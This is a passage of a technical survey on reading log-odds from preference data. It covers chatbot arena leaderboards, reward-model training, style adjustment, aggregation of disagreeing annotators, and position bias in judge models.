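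A prior keeps the scores finite by penalizing extreme utilities, which amounts to assuming before the vote that most items are fairly close together. With a normal prior of standard deviation 1 on each utility, an answer that wins 5–0 leads by 1.63. With a standard deviation of 3, it leads by 3.28. The half-vote correction, which acts like another mild prior, gave 2.40. The estimated lead depends largely on the choice of prior when votes are this scarce, but hardly at all after a few hundred votes on a closely contested pair.

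Many analysts use the bootstrap to estimate uncertainty in the scores. They draw a new set of votes at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, refit the scores, and do this perhaps a thousand times. The middle 95% of the refitted scores forms the interval. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) apply this method to a French arena in *What Wins a Vote?*, but warn that resampling single votes cannot account for people who vote repeatedly.

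### Arenas: few models, many votes

In a chatbot arena, users send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. Each model gets a score, so the log-odds describe how often one model's replies beat another's across the prompts users happen to send. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) reports that Chatbot Arena has 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, or over 26,000 comparisons per model. In theory, the number of random comparisons needed to estimate N scores grows at least as fast as N log N. For 130 models, N ln N is about 630, so the arena has more than enough comparisons even if the unknown constant is large.

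Large numbers of votes produce narrow intervals. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source code behind the leaderboard, includes an example fitted to about 140,000 votes. The example gives Gemini 2.5 Pro a rating of 1124, with a 95% interval from 1118 to 1131. On the usual Elo scale, that margin of error is about 0.04 in log-odds.

Anyone who converts ratings back into log-odds should check which formula produced them. In *RSI Arena* (2026), a 100-point lead means an expected 64% of the votes, as in chess. Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) has also described multiplying the logistic-regression coefficients by 400 and adding 1000. If those coefficients use natural logarithms, as the formula suggests, a 100-point lead would mean only 56% of the votes.

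Arenas also differ in how they handle ties. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), where people play two computer-built games and choose the better one, counts a tie as half a win for each side. *SciArena* (2025) gets the same result by counting every vote twice and, for a tie, giving one vote to each side. Zilinskas and colleagues leave ties out. *3D GameDev Arena* also gives more weight to votes from matchups that it sampled less often. If the Bradley–Terry model were exactly right, this weighting would not change the values the scores converge to. If the model is not exactly right, unweighted votes would let the most frequent matchups dominate the scores.

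Log-odds for a particular pair can be wrong even when the intervals are narrow, because the intervals are valid only if the statistical model is correct. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested that model on 1.8 million Arena votes. Votes were 1.37 times as decisive as the scores implied between versions of the same model, 1.26 times between different sizes of one generation, and 1.12 times between models from the same company. If the factor of 1.37 multiplies the log-odds, a predicted 60% win rate for a new version over the old one is really about 64%.

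Thurstone's law may explain this. Much of what makes a judge's impression fluctuate is common to two related models, so their errors are positively correlated, and the same utility gap produces larger log-odds. The finding matters most to developers, who usually want to know whether a new version beats the last. A correction with four to six parameters barely changed the leaderboard's order, so the finding matters less to people reading it. The correction roughly halved the error on held-out votes, but its benefit for newly released models was too small for the study's test to confirm.

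### Reward-model data: many answers, one vote each

In the data for a reward model, by contrast, annotators usually compare each answer with only one other answer, once. A dataset of N answers therefore contains about N/2 comparisons, fewer than N log N by a factor that grows with N. No comparison links one pair to another, and within each pair one answer has the only win. Such data fail the connection condition in both ways, so no method can estimate a separate utility for each answer from the votes alone.

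The way out is to describe answers by features they share and to estimate the value of the features. Sun and colleagues trace this approach to Springall, who in 1973 made utility a weighted sum of an item's measured characteristics. The log-odds then depend on how the two answers differ:

log-odds for A over B = w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + …

Here a₁ and b₁ are the values of the first feature in answers A and B, and w₁ is its weight. In a reward model, the neural network's features are an embedding, a long list of numbers that a language model computes from the prompt and the answer. The network can then score an answer that nobody has compared with another answer.

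For example, take 100 different questions, each with two answers and one vote. In every pair, only one answer includes a worked example, and that answer wins in 70 of the pairs. One vote is too few to estimate a pair's log-odds. But a regression with the worked example as its only feature pools the votes as if they were all on one pair, so it estimates the feature's weight as ln(70/30) = 0.85, with a standard error of 0.22.

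This borrowing is justified only if the pairs are alike in what the features leave out. Suppose that half the questions are about mathematics, where the worked example wins 90% of the time, and half are small talk, where it wins 50%. The correct log-odds are 2.20 and 0, so the estimate of 0.85 from the overall 70% win rate is wrong for every question. Adding the topic as a feature and letting the weight depend on it would solve the problem. If an embedding replaces the hand-chosen features, the network has to learn such distinctions from the votes.

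One vote per pair also cannot show whether people disagree about each pair or all agree on each pair but favour the example in some pairs and not in others. The 70–30 result would look the same if every reader liked the example in 70 of the questions and disliked it in the other 30. Then the true log-odds would be infinite, positive for some pairs and negative for others. Distinguishing the two situations would require further features or repeated votes on the same pair.

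Correlated features cause another error. If the longer answers in the training data are also the more accurate ones, a network can fit the votes well by rewarding length. Its log-odds will be reasonable for answers like those in the data but badly wrong for a long answer full of padding, and a policy trained against the network will be rewarded for writing such answers.

Sun and colleagues prove that, if the true preferences vary smoothly enough with the embedding, a well-fitted network's error in predicting preference probabilities tends to zero as the number of comparisons n grows. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their bound on this error shrinks in proportion to n^(−s/(s + d)), where d is the number of coordinates in the embedding and s is larger for smoother preferences. If s and d are both 2, four times as many comparisons halve the bound, but if d is 1,000 instead, halving it takes 2^501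 times as many, which is impossible. The theorem shows that the method works in principle, but its success in practice presumably depends on human preferences varying along far fewer dimensions than the embedding has.

The regression can also use comparisons between answers to different prompts, which Sun and colleagues argue can be more informative. Such comparisons would also help to fix the zero point, which is otherwise arbitrary for each prompt. However, they are stranger for the annotator, who might have to say whether a poem is a better response to its prompt than a tax explanation is to another.

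### Terms for length and style

The same regression can include features in an arena, alongside the models' scores. The purpose there is to separate a model's strength from its habits of presentation. The formula becomes

log-odds for A over B = β_A − β_B + γ₁Δ₁ + γ₂Δ₂ + …

where β is a model's score, each Δ is a difference between the two replies, such as length, and each γ is the log-odds associated with one unit of that difference. Because every model has its own score, a consistently long-winded model does not by itself determine the coefficient for length. The evidence comes from how results change when the difference in length between two models' replies is larger or smaller than usual.

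In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added terms for length, headers, bold text and lists to that leaderboard in 2024. They measured length as the difference between the two replies' token counts divided by their sum, so 520 tokens against 500 gives 0.02, while 40 against 20 gives 0.33. Length was the dominant style factor. With the terms included, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. According to *RSI Arena*, the adjusted ranking has been the leaderboard's default view since May 2025. Scale AI's rival leaderboard, described in its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, also adjusts for how long replies take to load.

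Zilinskas and colleagues give the most detailed recent figures. Their data come from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government, and include about 137,000 decisive votes on 116 models. For each vote, they reconstructed the text the user had seen before voting. Each percentage is the increase in a reply's odds of winning when it has one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival.

| Feature | Fitted alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
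|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

Most of the estimates shrink across the table because the features tend to occur together. Lists look important when they are the only feature included, partly because replies with lists are also longer and have more bold text. With all the features included, the effect of lists is indistinguishable from zero. The last column uses about 10,000 fewer votes, but this does not explain the fall in the estimate for bold text, which was +20.4% on the smaller set without the extra terms.

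In the full model, length is associated with 8.3% higher odds. Vocabulary variety, measured as the share of distinct words in a moving 50-word window, is associated with 16.8% higher odds. These effects are modest for a single vote. For example, 11% higher odds add 0.10 to the log-odds and raise the chance of winning an even contest from 50% to 52.6%.

The effect on the ranking is larger. Adjusting for formatting alone moved Mistral Large from 3rd place to 24th and GPT-5.3 from 45th to 27th, even though the adjusted and original ratings correlated at 0.985. Many models evidently have ratings so close that small changes reorder them. Adjusting for all the features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places.

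The adjusted ranking estimates how people would vote if the two replies had the same measured style. It would be wrong to call it the true ranking, because a longer reply may win by being more complete, and removing the effect of length then removes some of the quality. Li and colleagues make a similar point about step-by-step explanations, which may make a reply both longer and better. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with outside benchmarks and found no evidence that the adjusted version was a better measure of capability. They recommend publishing both, which seems right because the difference between the two shows how much a model's position depends on presentation, though not whether that presentation deserved the votes.

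The regression can also include the constant for presentation order that Bradley discusses. In the Compar:IA data, the reply labelled A won 49.94% of the time, so the estimated constant is practically zero. However, the release was balanced by construction, so this is weaker evidence about how voters behave. Judge models often show a much clearer bias toward one position.

### Letting the data choose the curve

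Covariates change the inputs to the log-odds but not the logistic curve. That curve follows from an assumption about noise, which Yamasaki's isotonic Bradley–Terry model relaxes. Each item still has a single score, and a larger score gap never lowers the higher-scoring item's chance of winning, but the model estimates the curve's shape from the votes.

The algorithm alternates between fitting the scores and fitting the curve. An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit provides the first scores. The algorithm then sorts the pairs by the gap between their scores and looks for places where a larger gap has a lower win rate. If pairs with gaps of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 have win rates of 55%, 70% and 60%, the last two rates are out of order, so it replaces both with their average, 65%. Once all the rates are in order, it joins the points with straight lines to form the new curve. It can then adjust the scores to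 fit this curve and repeat the process. Too many rounds cause overfitting, so Yamasaki chose the number of rounds by cross-validation, testing each choice on data held back from the fit.

Yamasaki tested the model on one season each of Premier League football, Major League Baseball and men's professional tennis, fitting it to some pairs of opponents and predicting the results of others. The errors below are mean squared differences between the predicted and actual win rates.

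| Sport | Pairs used for fitting | Bradley–Terry error | Isotonic error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 10% | 0.219 | 0.213 |
| Football | 90% | 0.088 | 0.089 |
| Baseball | 10% | 0.141 | 0.136 |
| Baseball | 90% | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| Tennis | 30% | 0.402 | 0.340 |
| Tennis | 90% | 0.254 | 0.253 |

The isotonic model helped most when data were scarce. With most of the pairs available, it made no meaningful difference in football or baseball. Its rankings improved slightly in most cases. In football with 90% of the pairs, Kendall's tau (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for none) rose from 0.410 to 0.424. Part of the improvement comes from predicting exact ties for pairs the data cannot separate.

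Even with 90% of the pairs, both models predicted tennis matches worse than a baseline of 50% for every match, which would give an error of at most 0.25. Most pairs of players who met did so only once, and the ordinary model produced extreme scores from very little evidence. A prior might have prevented this without a new curve, but the comparison did not test that.

Simulations give clearer evidence about the shape of the curve. When Yamasaki generated results from a curve with much heavier tails than the logistic, the isotonic model predicted better even with plentiful data. The isotonic model helped only with small samples when the true curve was logistic. A gain that persists in a large dataset would therefore suggest that the logistic curve is wrong. Nobody has yet shown such a gain for human votes on chatbot answers, and the tests on real data involved only sport.

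The isotonic model is also a poor source of log-odds because its curve can reach exactly 0 or 1, where the log-odds are infinite. If an outcome given probability 0 occurs even once, the usual training loss becomes infinite. Yamasaki therefore considers the model unsuitable for predicting probabilities when predictions are judged by that loss.

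## What pooled log-odds mean when people disagree

Suppose that 60% of votes go to poem A and 40% to poem B. The pooled log-odds, calculated from everyone's votes together, are ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. This could happen because every reader is unsure and would pick A six times in ten, or because 60% of readers would always pick A and 40% would always pick B. The value 0.41 describes each reader's preference in the first case but no reader's preference in the second.

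One vote per reader cannot reveal which situation holds. Each new reader votes for A with probability 0.6 in both, so a larger sample only measures the 0.6 more precisely. Asking each reader twice does reveal it. An unsure reader picks A both times with probability 0.36, whereas 60% of the divided readers do. In general, if p_i is reader i's own probability of choosing A, then

share choosing A twice = (average p_i)² + variance of p_i

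The excess over the squared average, here 0.60 − 0.36 = 0.24, measures how much readers differ from one another. This works only if each reader's two judgements are independent, because a reader who remembers the first answer and repeats it will seem more certain than they are.

### Pooled log-odds and average utility

Even if each person's own log-odds equal a utility difference, pooled log-odds generally don't equal the average of these differences.

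| Population | Average utility difference | Votes for A | Pooled log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half at +3, half at −1 | 1.0 | 61% | 0.45 |
| 60% at −2, 40% at +4 | 0.4 | 46% | −0.14 |

In the first population, people with log-odds of +3 choose A 95% of the time and people with −1 choose it 27% of the time. On average, they choose A 61% of the time. This corresponds to log-odds of 0.45, less than half the average utility difference. In the second population, the majority choose A 12% of the time and the minority choose it 98% of the time. B wins the vote even though A has the higher average utility.

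The gap arises because strengthening a preference changes votes less when the preference is already strong. Raising someone's log-odds from 0 to 2 adds 38 percentage points to their chance of choosing A, while raising them from 2 to 4 adds only 10. The minority in the second population feel twice as strongly as the majority, but the extra strength has little effect on their votes.

### Whether utilities can be compared between people

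An average utility makes sense only if one unit of utility means the same for everyone. Choices alone cannot establish this, because the Bradley–Terry model measures each person's utilities in units of that person's own noise. Suppose the minority in the second population are more consistent judges, with half the noise of the majority. Their log-odds of +4 then represent a utility difference of only 2 in the majority's units. With the same votes, the average becomes 0.6 × (−2) + 0.4 × 2 = −0.4, which favours B.

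Someone who refuses to compare utilities between people can still use vote shares and each group's own preferences, and can still call one answer better than another if everybody prefers it. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) builds on this last idea by treating the preferences of different groups as separate objectives. It looks for Pareto-optimal policies, which cannot be changed to serve one group better without serving another worse. This criterion does not choose between A and B in either population above, because some people prefer A and others prefer B.

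Even if people's utilities share a common unit, each person's zero point is still unknown. Suppose one group values A at 3 and B at 0, while another values A at 0 and B at 1. A developer who compares answers by the utility of the worse-off group would be indifferent, since that utility is 0 for both. Adding 5 to all of the second group's utilities changes no one's preferences, but it makes A look better, with a minimum of 3 against 0. Adding 5 to the first group's utilities instead makes B look better. Weighted averages avoid this problem because the constant raises both answers' averages by the same amount. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted averages avoid it. They regard equal weights as the natural choice, but say that choosing weights is a social and policy question and that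 a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

### What a single reward model learns

If there are only two answers, a well-trained reward model's margin converges to the pooled log-odds. With three or more, the pooled log-odds of A over B and of B over C usually don't sum to those of A over C, even when each person's do, because a mixture of different Bradley–Terry models is usually not a Bradley–Terry model. The reward model's margins always sum this way, so in these cases they can only approximate the pooled log-odds.

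*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies "hidden context", which is anything that affects a vote but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who is voting or which instructions they had. It proves that the compromise is Borda count, meaning that the fitted scores rank answers by their average chance of beating the others, as the voting rule of that name does. The theorem assumes unlimited votes, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model that can give each answer any score.

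The proof uses the fact that the best fit makes each answer's predicted wins equal its actual wins. Suppose that A has the higher Borda count but B's score is at least as high as A's. The model would then predict at least as many wins for B as for A. But A actually won more, so A must have the higher score.

The Borda ranking agrees with average utility when individual departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. The two can differ when some answers divide people more than others. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot helps school students apply to college. Most users come from richer families and would slightly rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. The poorer minority depend on the information. Including it gives higher average utility, even though most users would vote to leave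 it out.

No algorithm can always tell from anonymous single votes which option has the higher average utility. A population with 60% of people at −2 and 40% at +4 produces the same votes on A and B as one in which everyone is at −0.14. Average utility favours A in the first population and B in the second, so any rule that uses only the votes must be wrong about one of them. Shirali and colleagues prove a general version of this result for any model in which choice probabilities change continuously with utility.

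Borda count also depends on which rivals an answer faces. In another of their examples, two equally common types of user assign these utilities:

| Answer | Type 1 | Type 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Y | 1 | 9 | 5.0 |
| Z | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

Y beats X in 50.2% of comparisons, but X beats Z in 57% and Y beats Z in only 52%. If Z makes up 2% of the rivals and X and Y share the rest equally, Y has the higher Borda count, but if Z makes up 4%, X does. The ranking depends on the mix of comparisons even with unlimited data.

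Shirali and colleagues estimated utilities for different groups from 1,519 questions in 19 Pew Research Center surveys to see how often this matters. Changing the mix of rival options could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top option for 136 (9%). These percentages may not carry over to reward models, because they are based on survey options rather than chatbot answers and the utilities came from a model. Still, the problem does arise outside invented examples, though most rankings were stable.

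### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much these errors can reduce average utility. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 2 means that some population could get only half the average utility available to it.

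They assume that each person has utilities between 0 and 1 and log-odds of β(u_A − u_B). The factor β is the same for everyone and equals the largest log-odds that anybody can have. With one comparison per person and many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

A policy free to maximise a single fitted reward has a distortion no greater than the square of this number.

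| β | Strongest possible preference | Distortion no method can avoid | Upper limit for a single reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The lower limit comes from a population whose votes split evenly on every pair of answers. Let β be 5, and suppose that 20% of people value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0. The other 80% value the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.1. Against any other answer, the minority choose the special answer 99.3% of the time and the majority choose it 38% of the time, so it gets half the votes overall. The other pairs also split evenly, because each person values those answers equally. The special answer has an average utility of 0.20, compared with 0.08 for each of the others, but a method that uses only these votes can't identify it more reliably than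 picking at random.

The upper limit follows from the shape of the logistic curve. The curve is steepest at zero, and its average slope between 0 and β is smaller. Gölz and colleagues use these two slopes to bound vote shares by straight-line functions of average utility. The formula above is the ratio of the slopes. Their proof for a single reward uses the bounds twice, so the ratio is squared.

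Distortion is worse when the policy must stay close to a reference model, and can then grow exponentially with β. In the construction that shows this, almost every comparison involves a popular answer c that the reference model hardly ever produces. The reward model fits those comparisons closely but scores a wrongly relative to b, and these are the only two answers the policy can realistically choose between. The proof requires the mix of answers in the comparisons to differ greatly from the reference model's own mix. Whether distortion can grow this fast when the two match is an open question.

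An alternative method, Nash learning from human feedback, avoids this failure. It looks for a policy that wins at least half its comparisons, on average, against any other permitted policy. Those other policies include the one with the highest average utility, so the chosen policy at least ties with it. Applying the straight-line bounds once then limits the loss, and the distortion never exceeds the lower limit in the table, whatever the reference model.

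These bounds are worst cases, and they depend on where zero utility lies as well as on a common unit. Adding 1 to every utility in the example with the special answer would leave the votes unchanged but reduce the ratio from 0.20/0.08 = 2.5 to 1.20/1.08 = 1.1. The bounds show that average utility can differ greatly without the votes reflecting it, but they do not estimate how much utility real chatbots lose.

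### Cycles and richer representations

Pooling can also produce cyclic preferences even when each person's preferences are consistent. Suppose three equal groups of readers rank three poems A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B, and everyone is certain of their ranking. Two-thirds of readers then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The pooled log-odds are 0.69 for each comparison, so no set of scores for the poems can match all three.

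*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* examines how such cycles interact with a reward model's embedding. It assumes that each annotator follows a Bradley–Terry model, and it splits the reward model's excess loss over a perfect predictor of pooled votes into two parts. One part comes from answers that the embedding does not distinguish, and the other comes from vote shares that no single set of scores could reproduce.

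The paper illustrates the split between embedding loss and agreement cost with a similar cycle. Suppose the embedding records only whether a poem rhymes, and that A and C rhyme but B doesn't. The rhyming poem wins two-thirds of the time when A meets B and one-third when C meets B, so on average rhyme seems not to matter. The model therefore predicts 50% for every comparison, and its excess loss of 0.057 per comparison is all embedding loss. An embedding that distinguishes all three poems has no embedding loss, but the cycle makes the best scores equal, so the predictions don't change. The excess loss is still 0.057 and is now all agreement cost.

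The paper's general result is a lower bound on excess loss with one term for each part. For a cycle in which every majority is at least 50% + δ, the log-odds sum to at least three times ln[(1 + 2δ)/(1 − 2δ)], while the score differences sum to zero. The scores therefore misfit at least one pair, and the proof converts this misfit into loss. If each richer embedding keeps every distinction that the simpler ones made, making the embedding richer cannot increase the embedding term or reduce a lower limit on the frequency of visible cycles.

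The paper concludes that an embedding of intermediate size can be best, and reports that total excess loss was often lowest at such a size in tests on synthetic votes, joke ratings and sushi rankings. But if a richer embedding keeps all the old distinctions, a model can ignore the new ones and reproduce its old scores, so the lowest achievable loss on the pooled votes cannot rise. Any increase must come from something else, such as imperfect fitting or limits on the permitted scores. The decomposition is still useful for diagnosis, because a larger network won't remove the remaining loss when most of it is agreement cost.

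### Measuring disagreement

If the pooled share is p, two randomly chosen annotators disagree about the same pair with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 48% for a 60% vote. This holds whether everyone is unsure or the group is divided. The two cases differ in how often people disagree with themselves when they judge the pair again, which is 48% of the time for the unsure annotators and never for the divided ones. In the population with half at +3 and half at −1, different people disagree 48% of the time and the same person 24% of the time, so about half of the disagreement reflects lasting differences between people.

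Most reward-model datasets have one vote per pair, so neither rate can be calculated directly. Siththaranjan and colleagues offer an indirect measure, based on a model that predicts a distribution of utilities for each answer instead of one score. In one version, each distribution is normal with its own mean and standard deviation, as in Thurstone's law with unequal dispersions. In another, the model assigns probabilities to a fixed list of utility values. The measure, r², is the share of variation in utility that the text of the prompt and answer explains, so a lower r² means more hidden context.

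The method was tested on HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which raters judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. Combining the halves without indicating which criterion was used for each pair creates a known source of conflict.

| Training data | r², bell curves | r², list of values |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

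Both versions detected the conflict, but their r² values for the same data are very different, so r² is better for comparing datasets than for measuring how much people disagree. It also cannot distinguish divided groups from unsure ones. Shirali and colleagues prove that no standard estimator can reliably recover the variance between people from anonymous votes. Methods that predict distributions appear to avoid this limit only by assuming the form of those distributions and attributing all inconsistency, including a single person's hesitation, to hidden context.

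Predicted distributions can still make a reward model more cautious if answers are scored by the low end of the distribution. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on both halves of HH-RLHF scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25% of these prompts. Scoring each answer by the bottom 1% of its predicted distribution, which penalises answers that people disagree about, reduced this to 20% with bell curves and 13% with a list of values. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell slightly, from 68.2% to 66.4% and 66.2% respectively. Scoring by the average of the distribution instead raised the failure rate to 30% and 32%, so the improvement came from using the low end.

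### Using information about annotators

Developers who know which votes came from the same person can estimate how much people disagree. One approach from Shirali and colleagues needs only two votes from each annotator, which can be on different questions. A model trained on these pairs predicts how often one person would choose A twice, which gives the variance of p_i. Dividing by the squared slope of the logistic curve converts this into an approximate variance in utility. For the population with half at +3 and half at −1, the average utility difference of 1 would suggest a 73% vote for A. Correcting for the variance lowers this to 59%, much closer to the true 61%. Developers can apply the same correction in reverse to get a better estimate of average utility from the pooled vote.

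If every type of user votes on each pair, keeping only the unanimous verdicts recovers the average exactly. In the same population, the two types both choose A 25.6% of the time and both choose B 3.5% of the time. The log-odds of those outcomes are ln(25.6/3.5) = 2, the sum of +3 and −1, and half of this is the average, 1. This method discards 71% of the paired votes. For the population with 60% at −2 and 40% at +4, a representative panel of five would be unanimous only about one time in 540. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss of this kind that trains the policy directly and finds the right answer must discard every disagreement.

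A test of the unanimity method used three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. The reward model's ranking matched average utility on 93.9% of test pairs, up from 89.6% with ordinary training. The comparison somewhat favours the unanimity method, because the simulation kept drawing votes on each pair until all three types agreed, which would be expensive with real annotators.

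A less wasteful solution is to train a reward model for each group or person, then either average the scores or give each user a different policy. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) infer a hidden description of each user and feed it to the reward model. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) argue that when the groups are unknown, developers need preferences among three answers rather than two. A ranking of three answers contains several comparisons by one person, so it carries some of the same information as repeated votes.

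In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) take 550,000 ordinary anonymous comparisons and, for each one, subtract the rejected answer's embedding from the chosen answer's. The directions along which these differences vary most become separate rewards, and a few votes from a new user determine how much weight each reward gets. With a small base model, the best of the top 100 rewards reached 96% accuracy on comparisons about humour, where a single reward reached 69%. For user-friendliness, the figures were 80% and 51%. Picking the best reward on the test itself inflates these results. With about 80 comparisons, the best of 100 independent random guessers would score around 64%. The improvements are larger than this selection effect, but they show that the rewards capture different qualities of text, not that different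 groups of people value them.

Even an accurate reward model for each person may still serve some people badly. Kim and Choi point out in *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) that it is harder to train a policy on some users' rewards than on others'. They start a difficult user's training from policies already trained for easier users, and report average satisfaction 1.2 to 2.1 times that of the best alternative. The users were scripts with preferences about how simulated robots move, so the result has yet to be shown for chatbots.

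### Majority preference as a target

A developer may reasonably decide that average utility is the wrong goal. Counting votes doesn't require comparing how strongly different people feel, and it limits the influence of a few people with extreme views. Siththaranjan and colleagues criticise Borda count for neglecting the students who need Pell Grants, but they also warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A single policy also has advantages when developers want the same standard of truth or safety for everyone.

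A single reward model does not always follow majority rule. Suppose that 51% of people rank three answers A–B–C and 49% rank them B–C–A, all with certainty. A beats each rival with 51% of the vote. But B gets 49% against A and 100% against C, so B has the highest Borda count and reward. Xiao and colleagues, cited in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, find that reward-based training does respect pairwise majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison. The example does not meet that condition because it pools many people's votes on every pair.

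Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. A rater who prefers A to B and B to C can help A beat B by voting for C over B, which lowers B's score.

Even with two answers, the one that gets the most votes is not always the one most people prefer. If 60% of people lean slightly towards B, with log-odds of −0.5 for A over B, and 40% strongly favour A, with log-odds of +4, then A wins 62% of the votes. Pooled log-odds therefore reflect the strength of people's preferences to some extent, but less than average utility does. A developer who wants each person to count once, however weak their preference, would need to find out which answer each person usually prefers, which again takes repeated votes from each person.

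## Reading log-odds from reward models, judges and trained policies

A model can produce log-odds for any pair of answers in seconds, but the calculation depends on the kind of model. Reward models score answers, judge models assign probabilities to verdicts, and policies assign probabilities to the answers themselves.

### Scores from a reward model

A reward model's log-odds for poem A over poem B are the margin, which is A's score minus B's. The model scores each poem separately, so their order cannot affect the margin. Separate scoring also means that the model cannot check one answer against another for contradictions, such as different dates for the same event.

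The margin between two scores is in log-odds only if the model was trained with the logistic loss and nobody rescaled the scores afterwards. Dividing every score by ten turns a margin of 0.5 into 0.05, which implies an almost even split. The usual accuracy test would not detect this, because it measures only which answer scores higher.

### Verdict probabilities from a judge

The instructions to a judge model ask it to reply with the label of the better answer, A or B. Before writing each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The researcher takes the probabilities of the two labels at the point where the verdict should appear:

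log-odds for A over B = ln P("A") − ln P("B")

If "A" has probability 0.60 and "B" has 0.20, the log-odds are ln 3, or about 1.10, which implies a 75% preference for A. The remaining 0.20 belongs to other tokens and is not used in the calculation.

Some of that remainder may be a verdict in another form, such as a lower-case "a". *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which studies yes-or-no verdicts, therefore adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that express each verdict. It also examines a commercial service that reveals only the 20 most probable tokens. If the losing label is not among them, the researcher can only put a lower limit on the log-odds. For example, if the winning label has a probability of 0.99 and the twentieth token has a probability of 0.00001, the log-odds are at least 11.5.

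A more serious error occurs when the judge would have started with something other than a verdict, such as "Let me compare". Both labels then have small probabilities, and their ratio may have little to do with the answers. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, measured how often this happens. They asked five small open models for a one-character verdict on each pair of answers, presented in both orders. On JudgeBench, a set of mostly technical questions, three Qwen3 models would have started with something other than a verdict in at least one order on 12% to 49% of pairs.

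For 924 of these pairs, the researchers compared the more probable label with the verdict the model wrote when they let it continue. Swapping the order of the answers reversed the choice in 89.7% of pairs based on label probabilities, but in 47.5% based on written verdicts. In 827 of the 829 reversals based on label probabilities, the model favoured whichever answer came first.

Accuracy barely changed in most of the tests, partly because the models were close to guessing on these pairs under either method. Checking accuracy alone would miss the problem. Villuri and colleagues recommend reporting how often the most probable first token is a verdict, which requires no human labels. This figure must be measured again for each set-up, because changing the labels from X and Y to 1 and 2 raised it from 51% to 68% for the same model and questions. They tested only one family of models, with at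 most 8 billion parameters, so the size of the distortion in larger judges is unknown.

### Separating preference from position

Suppose that a judge gives poem A log-odds of 1.2 over poem B when A comes first, and −0.2 when A comes second. In the model of presentation order that Bradley discusses, the judge's preference for A, q, stays fixed, and whichever answer comes first gains a constant, b:

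A first: q + b = 1.2

A second: q − b = −0.2

The preference is half the sum of the two log-odds, 0.5, and the position effect is half their difference, 0.7. Without the position effect, the judge would pick A 62% of the time.

Both numbers must be log-odds for the same poem. Software often reports log-odds for whichever answer is in the first position. The second number is then +0.2, the preference is half the difference, and the position effect is half the sum. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) uses this version with written verdicts, scored from +2 for "A much better" to −2 for "B much better", so the method works even when a service reveals no probabilities. But this scoring treats the steps between verdicts as equal, and a strong preference combined with a strong position effect can be too large for the scale to record.

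Judging one pair of answers in both orders gives two log-odds and leaves two unknowns, the utility difference and the position effect b, so it cannot show whether b is constant. With many pairs, a researcher can check whether b is about the same each time. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, assume that each judge has its own constant b and prove that it can be estimated even if no pair appears in both orders. For example, if A comes first against B, B first against C, and C first against A, the utilities cancel and the three log-odds add up to 3b.

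The effect of position varies between judges in both size and direction. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that, on a collection of text summaries, GPT-4o-mini chose the second position in 273 of the 300 cases where it chose the same position in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 794 of 795 such cases, while the Qwen3 models favoured the first position.

Some researchers average the probabilities from the two orders instead of the log-odds. As with human votes, this understates the preference, giving 0.44 here instead of 0.5. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) shows that, for answers of similar quality, averaging probabilities multiplies the log-odds by about 1 − D², where D is the probability that the judge picks the first of two equally good answers minus the probability that it picks the second. With a position effect of 0.7, D is 0.34 and the factor is 0.89. If the judge picks the first of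 two equally good answers 90% of the time, D is 0.8 and the factor is 0.36, so a preference of 0.5 shrinks to about 0.18.

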